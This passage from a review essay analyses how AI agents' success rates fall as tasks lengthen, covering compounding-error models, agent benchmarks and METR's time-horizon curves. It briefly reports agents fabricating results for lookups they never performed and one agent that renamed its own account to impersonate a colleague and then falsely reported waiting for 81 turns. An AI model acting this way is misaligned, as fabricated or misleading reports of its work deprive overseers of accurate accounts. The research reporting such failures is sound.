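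The complaint about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but it applies to River Crossing, a different puzzle in the same paper. Pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original paper marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases and pointed out that their models mostly failed from three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, or with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few legal crossings exist. River Crossing therefore provides some evidence about planning but almost none about the effect of length.

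Supplying the algorithm made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues expected it to help, because carrying out a method should be easier than inventing one. But if the models already knew the method and were making mistakes in carrying it out, we would expect no improvement. Lawsen reported that, in a handful of trials, several models could write a correct program for 15 disks. That supports the view that they knew the method, but it is not evidence that they could carry it out by hand.

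The Apple team answered that the same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. But the "algorithm" in that prompt was a procedure for trying moves and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution, and only the Hanoi prompt supplied the plan.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran a better-designed test in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, which varied the length without changing the puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels to make memorised solutions useless, and they gave the models a rule that uses the move's number to determine which disk to move. Accuracy still fell as c grew for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

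Their explanation is that a model's attention to the right piece of text is always slightly off. These small errors add up over the length of the task, and a wrong token appears only when the total crosses a threshold. If the error can point in two independent directions, their formula for the chance of a fully correct answer of length c reduces to

1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. Take a model that gets half of all 100-move lists right. This formula predicts 94% at 50 moves and more than 99.9% at 25, where a constant error rate would give 71% and 84%. Short tests would look flawless until shortly before the length at which the model starts to fail, which makes them even worse guides than the basic model implies.

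Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the general formula mostly fitted well, while assuming a constant error rate per token did not. The general formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switches methods as the numbers get longer. The formula has two adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism behind it.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original "collapse of reasoning", but one that still matters for exact procedures. Reasoning models of 2025 made mistakes within tens or hundreds of simple moves, even though they had been given the method and were well within their output limits. Poor execution explains these mistakes at least as well as poor reasoning does. The evidence also covers only the case where a single model writes out every move unaided. Critics objected from the start that the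 models had no tools, and later experiments reached a million correct moves by splitting the work up and voting on each step.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate per move does not explain this, because the size of the puzzle would then make no difference to the opening moves. Zhao's chain of sums showed a similar effect, with more errors in the same opening steps when they were part of a longer task.

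### How far artificial tasks can be trusted

One weakness of the single-turn sum as a measure of long procedures is that a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel, in a fixed number of stages however long the list is. A future model might therefore learn to do it without carrying out a long chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrix multiplications, which probably allow no such shortcut. The results were similar. Without written reasoning, models could not multiply even two matrices, and with it they managed much longer chains. The multi-turn sum avoids the parallel shortcut because the model does not see the next word until it has answered.

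Even in these tasks, difficulty depends on more than the number of steps. When the researchers kept the total number of additions fixed and varied only how many came in each turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst at intermediate turn lengths. No single way of dividing the work was best for both models.

Most of the multi-turn results also come from models that had to answer without reasoning, a setup few developers would now choose for an accounts agent. A running sum has one right answer at every turn, and the model has no ledger to consult. Real agents can go wrong and recover in more ways, so the step counts from these experiments do not apply to office work.

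Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks by hand and estimated that the agent had kept building on its own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation). Nobody had planted the errors, so some of those agents may have repeated a mistake simply because they could not do the task.

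## Agent benchmarks that add steps to the same kind of task

In a running-sum task, the model has nothing to decide. Other studies let agents choose their own actions, use tools and see the results, and then compare short and long versions of similar work. For these comparisons, the basic formula predicts that an agent that succeeds on a short task with probability p will succeed on a task m times as long with probability p^m. If success falls faster than this, it suggests that the error rate is rising or the added steps are harder. A slower fall suggests that the agent is correcting some of its errors or that the longer task has fewer chances to fail than its length implies.

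### How fast success falls

The 396 tasks in *Beyond pass@1* cover software engineering, web research and document processing. They are grouped by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) and very long (more than two hours). The long tasks are different jobs, not extended versions of the short ones. For example, a short programming task is to fix one function, and a long one is to add login checks throughout an application. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, mean success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones.

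The paper concludes that success decays faster than compounding predicts, but its long-task results mostly show the opposite if long tasks are four times as long as short ones. Under that assumption, compounding predicts a long-task success rate of p⁴, where p is the success rate on short tasks. Eight of the ten models did better than this, including Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which scored 62.6% against a prediction of 29.5%. The paper's main example, Qwen3 30B, did worse, solving 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of long ones, against a prediction of 33.0%. The results on medium tasks, which the paper treats as twice as long as short ones, fit its conclusion better. Six of the ten models scored below p², one of them by a fraction of a point.

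The factor of four is also an assumption. The groups are defined by how long tasks take people, and by that measure a long task takes at least six times as long as a short one. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19.0% and all ten models do better than the formula predicts. Counting the agent's own actions could give another factor. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. So these results don't establish that success rates fall faster than compounding predicts.

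They don't establish that it is slower, either, because an average over many tasks can exceed the formula's prediction without any repair. Suppose a model always solves three-quarters of the short tasks and never solves the rest. If each long task repeated one short task four times, the model would still succeed on 75% of the long tasks, whereas p^4 gives 32%.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, tested newer models and controlled task length better. Their 1,050 tasks come from seven simulated business settings, such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. A generator lengthens a task by adding activities that depend on the results of earlier ones, and a scripted reference run confirms that the task can be done. The researchers measure length by the number of tokens exchanged between this reference run and its tools, so an agent's unnecessary steps don't affect it. They sort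 the tasks into five length bands, each with twice the upper limit of the one before. The predictions below apply the basic formula to each model's score in the shortest band.

| Model | Up to 64K tokens | 64K to 128K (predicted) | 512K to 1M (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 81.4% (81.0%) | 52.4% (18.5%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 61.4% (68.7%) | 22.9% (5.0%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 58.6% (61.8%) | 8.1% (2.1%) |
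| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 53.8% (56.0%) | 26.2% (1.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 23.3% (26.4%) | 1.9% (under 0.1%) |

When task length first doubles, success rates fall roughly as compounding predicts. Four models do slightly worse than predicted, perhaps because the shortest band has no lower limit and its typical task is less than half as long as the next band's. Over the whole range, every model does much better than predicted, partly because averaging such different settings flattens the combined curve, as in Zhao's mixtures of easy and hard tasks. In the longest band, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek still completed more than half of the tasks in social campaigns and in documentation, but all five models failed every task in research and in manufacturing.

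*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that success follows the formula for most combinations of model and task. Nine models worked on four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. The tasks were to keep several account balances, track one variable among distractions, apply a series of edits to a short string, and follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. A geometric curve fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations.

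The hidden chain is the task most like real agent work, because the agent makes its own tool calls and cannot plan the route in advance. Its results fit the law badly, because two models' success rates stayed high and then dropped suddenly. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four links and 20% of the time with eight. If its step accuracy were constant, 20% at eight links would imply about 45% at four. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% at eight links to 13% at sixteen, but constant step accuracy would imply only 36% at eight. Each measured rate appears to come from only 15 runs, but chance is very unlikely to produce gaps that large.

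Mittal also uses an average step accuracy of 0.61 to project 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and to the hundredth power it is practically zero. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce the higher figures, but only if some combinations of model and task had almost perfect step accuracy. That conflicts with Mittal's conclusion that step accuracy levels off well below 1 on any nontrivial task.

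The clearest cases of success rates falling faster than compounding predicts come from robot tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues had models control two simulated robot arms that handle coloured cubes. GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest level, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. The second level would have to contain about twelve tasks as hard as the first for compounding alone to explain GPT-5-mini's drop from 93% to 41%, and it involves only a handful. The robot benchmark *LADDER* (2026) shows a similar drop. Its learned controller, with a supervising model and a check on the robot's own sensor readings, completed 58.4% of tasks with two subgoals but only 8.3% of those with five, where compounding predicts 26%.

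### More steps or more text

A longer task has more steps and puts more text in the agent's context, and either could cause the decline. Mittal tried to separate the two by presenting the same operations in three ways. When they arrived one at a time with the full history in view, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When they all arrived in one message, the cut was about 33%, a difference that chance could explain. When they arrived one at a time with a shortened history, the cut was about 50%. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

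The experiment shows that shortening the history can make performance worse, but a model that keeps several balances may need the turns that were removed, just as an accounts agent needs old invoices to spot duplicates. In the other two versions, the amount of text also grew with the number of steps. A more direct test keeps the task the same and adds text. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes such a result for web agents. Success rates fell from 40% to 50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the context. Irrelevant prose also made a model lose count in Serval's ledger, which suggests that added text alone can do harm.

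Liu and colleagues measured how agents performed after the harness removed text they later needed. In activities that required earlier results, the agent's first attempt was acceptable 84.5% of the time when its context still held those results word for word, and 77.2% of the time when the harness had replaced them with a summary. Further attempts nearly closed the gap, to 91.8% and 89.8%, but took twice as many extra checks. *Beyond pass@1* tested a possible remedy, giving agents a notepad, which lowered the partial-credit scores of six models on the longer tasks and did not clearly raise any model's score.

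### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure length in different units, including human minutes, links in a chain, joined subtasks, and tokens in a reference run. Counting the agent's own actions would be even worse, because a failure can itself add many actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Most of its 98 actions were part of the failure, and only two changed anything outside the agent.

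Added steps can also be harder than the original ones. One robot agent tried to pick up a second cube while its gripper still held the first, a mistake that is impossible with one cube. *Beyond pass@1* reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that one error leads to another. But every task has three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a very long task usually involves more work.

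The tasks also differ in how much opportunity they give agents to fix mistakes. The cube-handling agents wrote a complete plan before anything moved, so they could not react to a dropped cube. In Mittal's string-editing task, one wrong edit makes everything after it wrong, and this task had the steepest decline of the three that gave their instructions step by step. The business agents could query the current state and got error messages when a step broke a rule. Within seven further checks, they fixed 87.9% of failed goals on the shortest tasks and 73.0% on the longest. Fixing that many failures would help explain why their success declined more slowly than the formula predicts.

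Failures that cause more failures could have the opposite effect, but this effect may be small. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions and 6.7% of runs in which failures were most frequent. The researchers then held the state of the house and the remaining number of actions fixed, and inserted either failed turns or the same amount of neutral text. The failed turns lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did. Most of the original gap must therefore have other causes, such as harder tasks or actions already used up.

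How researchers choose tasks and set limits can also steepen a curve. Wang, Bai and colleagues built their web and operating-system tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, since a task that the model solves four times in five can look the same after one attempt as a task it always solves. When the researchers join several such tasks, the model fails some of them, and those failures look like an effect of length. In *Beyond pass@1*, the harness stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or repeated the same call three times within six steps. The token limit in particular is more likely to end a long task than a short one.

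The models tested vary widely, and most are well behind those of December 2026. Mittal's three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) are small ones from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond pass@1* includes no closed models, though its three best open ones solved 80% to 83% of very long tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues name GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet as their models, but a caption in their paper attributes the same runs to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SkillHorizon's models are the most recent, but three of the five are light "Flash" versions and none belongs to the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families. All five also ran in the same harness, which may suit some better than others. Scores on the same long tasks ranged from 1.9% to 52.4%, so one model's breaking point is weak evidence of where another's will be.

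### Where long runs break

Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted 1,995 failed runs into seven categories: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning errors, false assumptions, forgetting a constraint that is still in the context, losing information that no longer fits in memory, and building on earlier mistakes. Planning errors were the most common, making up 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% in databases, 74.9% on the web and 36.7% in operating-system tasks. Building on earlier mistakes, the category closest to accumulating error, appeared only in operating-system tasks, where it made up 0.1% of failures.

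In these figures, "planning error" includes choosing or carrying out a wrong action when the overall plan is sound. Sinha and colleagues would call that an execution error, so the figures conflict less than they seem to with their view that execution, not planning, is to blame. Labels that name the immediate cause of a failure also tend to miss how mistakes accumulate. In one web run, the agent found the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, and said it would report the figure after visiting the video games page. It then kept moving between pages until it reached the 60-step limit without answering. A label for the last mistake would not show that the run failed because the agent kept repeating it. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked its labels against people's on only 40 runs.

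Wang, Wen and colleagues, who also used a language model as annotator, instead looked for the earliest fault that led to each of 95 failures. In the larger of their two collections, this fault came at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically followed much later. Of the earliest faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a lookup the agent had never performed. A constant error rate would also put the median near 18% if runs averaged between three and four faults, so an early first fault need not mean that the opening steps are especially risky.

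A problem was flagged in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief as the old one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in three areas where agents are already in use. Agents did not make more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, but they rarely detected or reversed their first mistake. If that holds generally, the basic formula with little repair describes many long runs fairly well.

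Agents that have to explore may fail for other reasons. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) tests whether agents can discover hidden rules through experiments, which took more than 400 tool calls on average in the heaviest setting. People scored much higher than the agents. The researchers traced eight types of error to gaps in basic ability and to what they call "in-context locking". Because these tasks have no set procedure, they reveal less about slips in a known routine.

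Automatic signs of breakdown need careful interpretation. *Beyond pass@1* tries to detect "meltdowns" by measuring how varied an agent's last five tool calls are. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models, appeared to melt down in 19% of very long runs, while most of the weaker models almost never did. But an agent can cross the meltdown threshold by using four different tools in five calls, as a competent programmer might when listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the tests. The measure would also miss an agent that repeats one call endlessly.

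The harness can also cause failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The published labels list another agent, usually the one browsing the web, as the cause of 21 of those 25 failures.

How visible a failure is matters as much for safety as where it starts. Many of the business agents stopped early. In the longest band of SkillHorizon, 54.0% of the failed final answers that the researchers could measure came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left. In the shortest band, the figure was 2.4%. A supervisor can easily spot a batch that is three-quarters unfinished. Failures among nearly complete runs are harder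 to see, and they became more common as tasks got longer. Of the runs that met at least 90% of their individual goals, 4.7% failed as a whole in the shortest band and 28.4% in the longest. In the finance setting, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of its individual goals on the longest tasks but got no task entirely right.

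## Success rates measured against human working time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. This unit applies to almost any job, whereas links in a chain, joined subtasks and tokens in a reference run each suit one benchmark and mean little outside it. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They estimated that leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people around 50 minutes, and that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR publishes much of its data, which other researchers have used to argue about how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

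### How METR turns timed tasks into a horizon

The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on the tasks are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each agent typically attempts every task six or eight times.

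METR fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, h and β, to each model's results. If t is the length of a task and p is the probability of success, then

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast the success rate changes on either side of h. The success rate forms a symmetrical S-shape, called a logistic curve, when plotted against the logarithm of t. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

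A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people whose times are measured are new to each task, and someone who works with the same code every day might need far less time. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

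### From one hour to a working week

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated its results for earlier models. The first three rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
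| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide because the suite has few tasks that challenge the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks in that range at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The difference between 12 and 16 hours in the table therefore means very little.

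METR extended the measurement in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main result, which is that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

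Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes on the original suite, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour, about an eleventh of its 12-hour 50% horizon. If the working week in the November update is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be 10 hours with a slope of 1, but less than 4 hours with a slope as shallow as Opus 4.6's.

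That widening gap could mean that newer models have become less dependable relative to the hardest work they can do. It could also come from how the curve is fitted. Barry, in a METR research note of March 2026, changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole S-curve, because one slope has to fit both ends. Barry also found that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than separate slopes did, which means much of the difference between models' slopes is probably noise. According to an earlier METR (2026) note on the limits of time horizons, getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

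### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the p^t model with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

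With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The constant-hazard curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

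Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours if the hazard rate were constant. Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed parts of a task, but he also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which by itself makes the combined curve fall more slowly.

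### A hazard that falls with length

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data in January 2026 with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for risks that change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t. λ sets the curve's time scale and is larger for more capable models, while k sets the curve's shape. The hazard rate is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1). If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with t, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about 24% each time t doubles.

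Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, compared with 0.37 for people. Better models had a larger λ but no lower k. Hamilton took this as a sign that scaling up reduces errors but doesn't give models the human ability to settle into a task and stop failing.

Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The improved fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would produce that pattern, but the model's fitted k was much like those of other agents.

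The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others, and the logistic curve fitted slightly better in a combined analysis. The logistic curve's hazard rate also falls with task length whenever β is 1 or less, as it was for nearly all the early models. The two curves differ mainly for very short and very long tasks.

### The 99% horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Setting S(t) to 0.5 and then to another success rate s, and dividing one equation by the other to remove λ, gives the horizon at s:

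T_s = 16 hours × (ln(1/s) / ln 2)^(1/k)

For 99% success, the term in brackets is 0.0145. With k = 1, the 99% horizon is 16 hours × 0.0145, or about 14 minutes. With k = 0.6, the exponent is 1.67, so the multiplier falls to 0.00086 and the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds.

| Curve through 50% at 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 1 (constant hazard) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
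| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 9% |
| Logistic, β = 0.73 | 2.4 hours | 1 minute 50 seconds | 16% |

The third and fifth rows agree at 50% and 80%, the two levels that METR reports, but differ by a factor of two at 99%. Ord put the gap at a factor of 20 for the curves as Hamilton fitted them. He slightly preferred the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible in advance, but added that the more important lesson may be that nobody knows which curve is right.

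Neither curve is very reliable that far from the middle. A person with a 16-hour horizon and Hamilton's human k of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of about 0.6 seconds, which is absurd for a competent professional. Some failures on short tasks, such as typing slips or misread instructions, probably have nothing to do with length, but a curve that depends only on length can only fit them as effects of length. In one of Barry's alternatives, every agent fails at least 0.5% of the time, however easy the task is. If that minimum were above 1%, no agent would have a 99% horizon.

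METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could dominate the result. If three of the suite's 228 tasks had broken scoring programs, a perfect agent would appear to fail more than 1% of the time. Hamilton estimated that it could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at the extreme. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, which have had almost the same doubling time.

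Even if the 50% and 99% horizons grow at the same rate, the lag between them depends on the shape of the curve. If both double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon with k = 1, and about 37 months after it with k = 0.6. The wait for dependable work would therefore be longer if the hazard falls with task length.

A falling hazard has the opposite effect on very long projects. In the table, an agent attempting a project ten times as long as its 50% horizon succeeds once in a thousand attempts if the hazard is constant, and once in about sixteen if k is 0.6. The claim that unreliability protects people from long harmful projects is therefore weaker than the half-life model suggests, at least for projects that resemble METR's tasks and allow more than one attempt.

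### Harder parts instead of more parts

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton offered a different reason why success falls with task length. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include an especially hard one, and in Hilton's model the hardest part alone decides the outcome. Bradley–Terry scores rate players from the results of their matches and are closely related to chess ratings.

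In the model, the task draws n_T random numbers and the agent draws n_M from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number of all. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of success is

n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the task's length, this is METR's curve with β = 1. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, the agent succeeds one time in three, compared with one in four under a constant hazard rate. Hilton then checked the slopes that METR's code had fitted, which ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01 and people at 0.56. Most of the models' slopes were a little below 1, as Hilton would expect if errors in the measured task lengths flatten the curve.

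Hilton accepted that the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors and that his own leaves out failures on the easier parts. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model an agent as facing the parts one by one, each with its own random difficulty, and that he expected better models to replace his own.

METR's repeated runs show that success depends heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six independent runs would all succeed on fewer than 2% of tasks. Hilton's model comes closer, predicting that six runs would all succeed on about 14% of tasks at the 50% horizon if a task keeps its highest number and the agent draws again in each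 run. The real tasks seem to vary even more than this model predicts.

### Falling across tasks, rising within a run

Hamilton concluded from the low values of k that models "don't accumulate errors and get worse" but improve as they go on. That seems to contradict the controlled experiments, in which errors became more frequent as a run continued, partly through self-conditioning. But METR's data record only the final result of each task, so they don't show how the error rate changes during a run. A 10-hour task is also a different job from a 1-hour task, with its own difficulty. Hamilton acknowledges part of this problem by writing "task time/difficulty" throughout, since the data cannot separate the two.

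A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce a falling hazard, as Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper and Zhao later demonstrated. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on about 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. If these rates are read as a single survival curve, the agent appears to fail 25% of the time in the first hour and an average of about 5% of the time in each of the next nine, even though its hazard is constant within each kind of task.

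The hazard can rise within every task without rising in the combined results. Suppose both kinds of task keep the same half-lives as before but follow a Weibull curve with k = 1.2, so that the hazard rises as either kind gets longer. Success is still about 75% at one hour and 48% at ten, and a single curve fitted to the combined results would have a k well below 1.

Measuring task length in human working time can have a similar effect, because working time is not a count of steps. A person may spend hours of a long task reading, thinking or waiting for a program to finish. If longer tasks contain fewer decisions per hour, the hazard per hour falls even when the risk per decision is constant.

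Hamilton's interpretation could still be correct. Long software tasks often let an agent run its code, see an error message and try again, and some of the fall in hazard may well come from these repairs. Showing that would require records of when each run went wrong and whether the agent recovered, or results from the same task at several lengths. METR's pass-or-fail results include neither, so they give no reason to expect an agent's error rate to fall between invoice 1 and invoice 300.

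### Disputes over the human times and the curve

Statistical critics in 2026 have mostly questioned the size of the horizons, not their growth. The human times are one weak point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

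Such errors inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, because tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. Barry's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Horizons may also be biased downward, because METR averages only successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

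The choice of tasks may matter more than either. Excluding the minority of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply very good at a few optimisation problems among them.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested the assumption that AI difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve, shared by 26 models, that converts human time into difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, it rises in an almost straight line. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. It implies that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes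 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with treating task length as a count of chances to fail, because a task 15 times as long should then be clearly harder. One possible cause of the flat stretch is that the suite combines three collections of tasks that METR built separately.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four models of progress that match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. According to its full title, METR's 80% horizons are also off by an order of magnitude. Barry's alternative curves moved those horizons by a factor of two at most, so even the 80% level is in dispute, although there is far more data there than at 99%.

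### Three hundred invoices as one task or many

A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only if you know about the earlier ones. METR does not count a batch of repeated work as a long task. In its example, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work.

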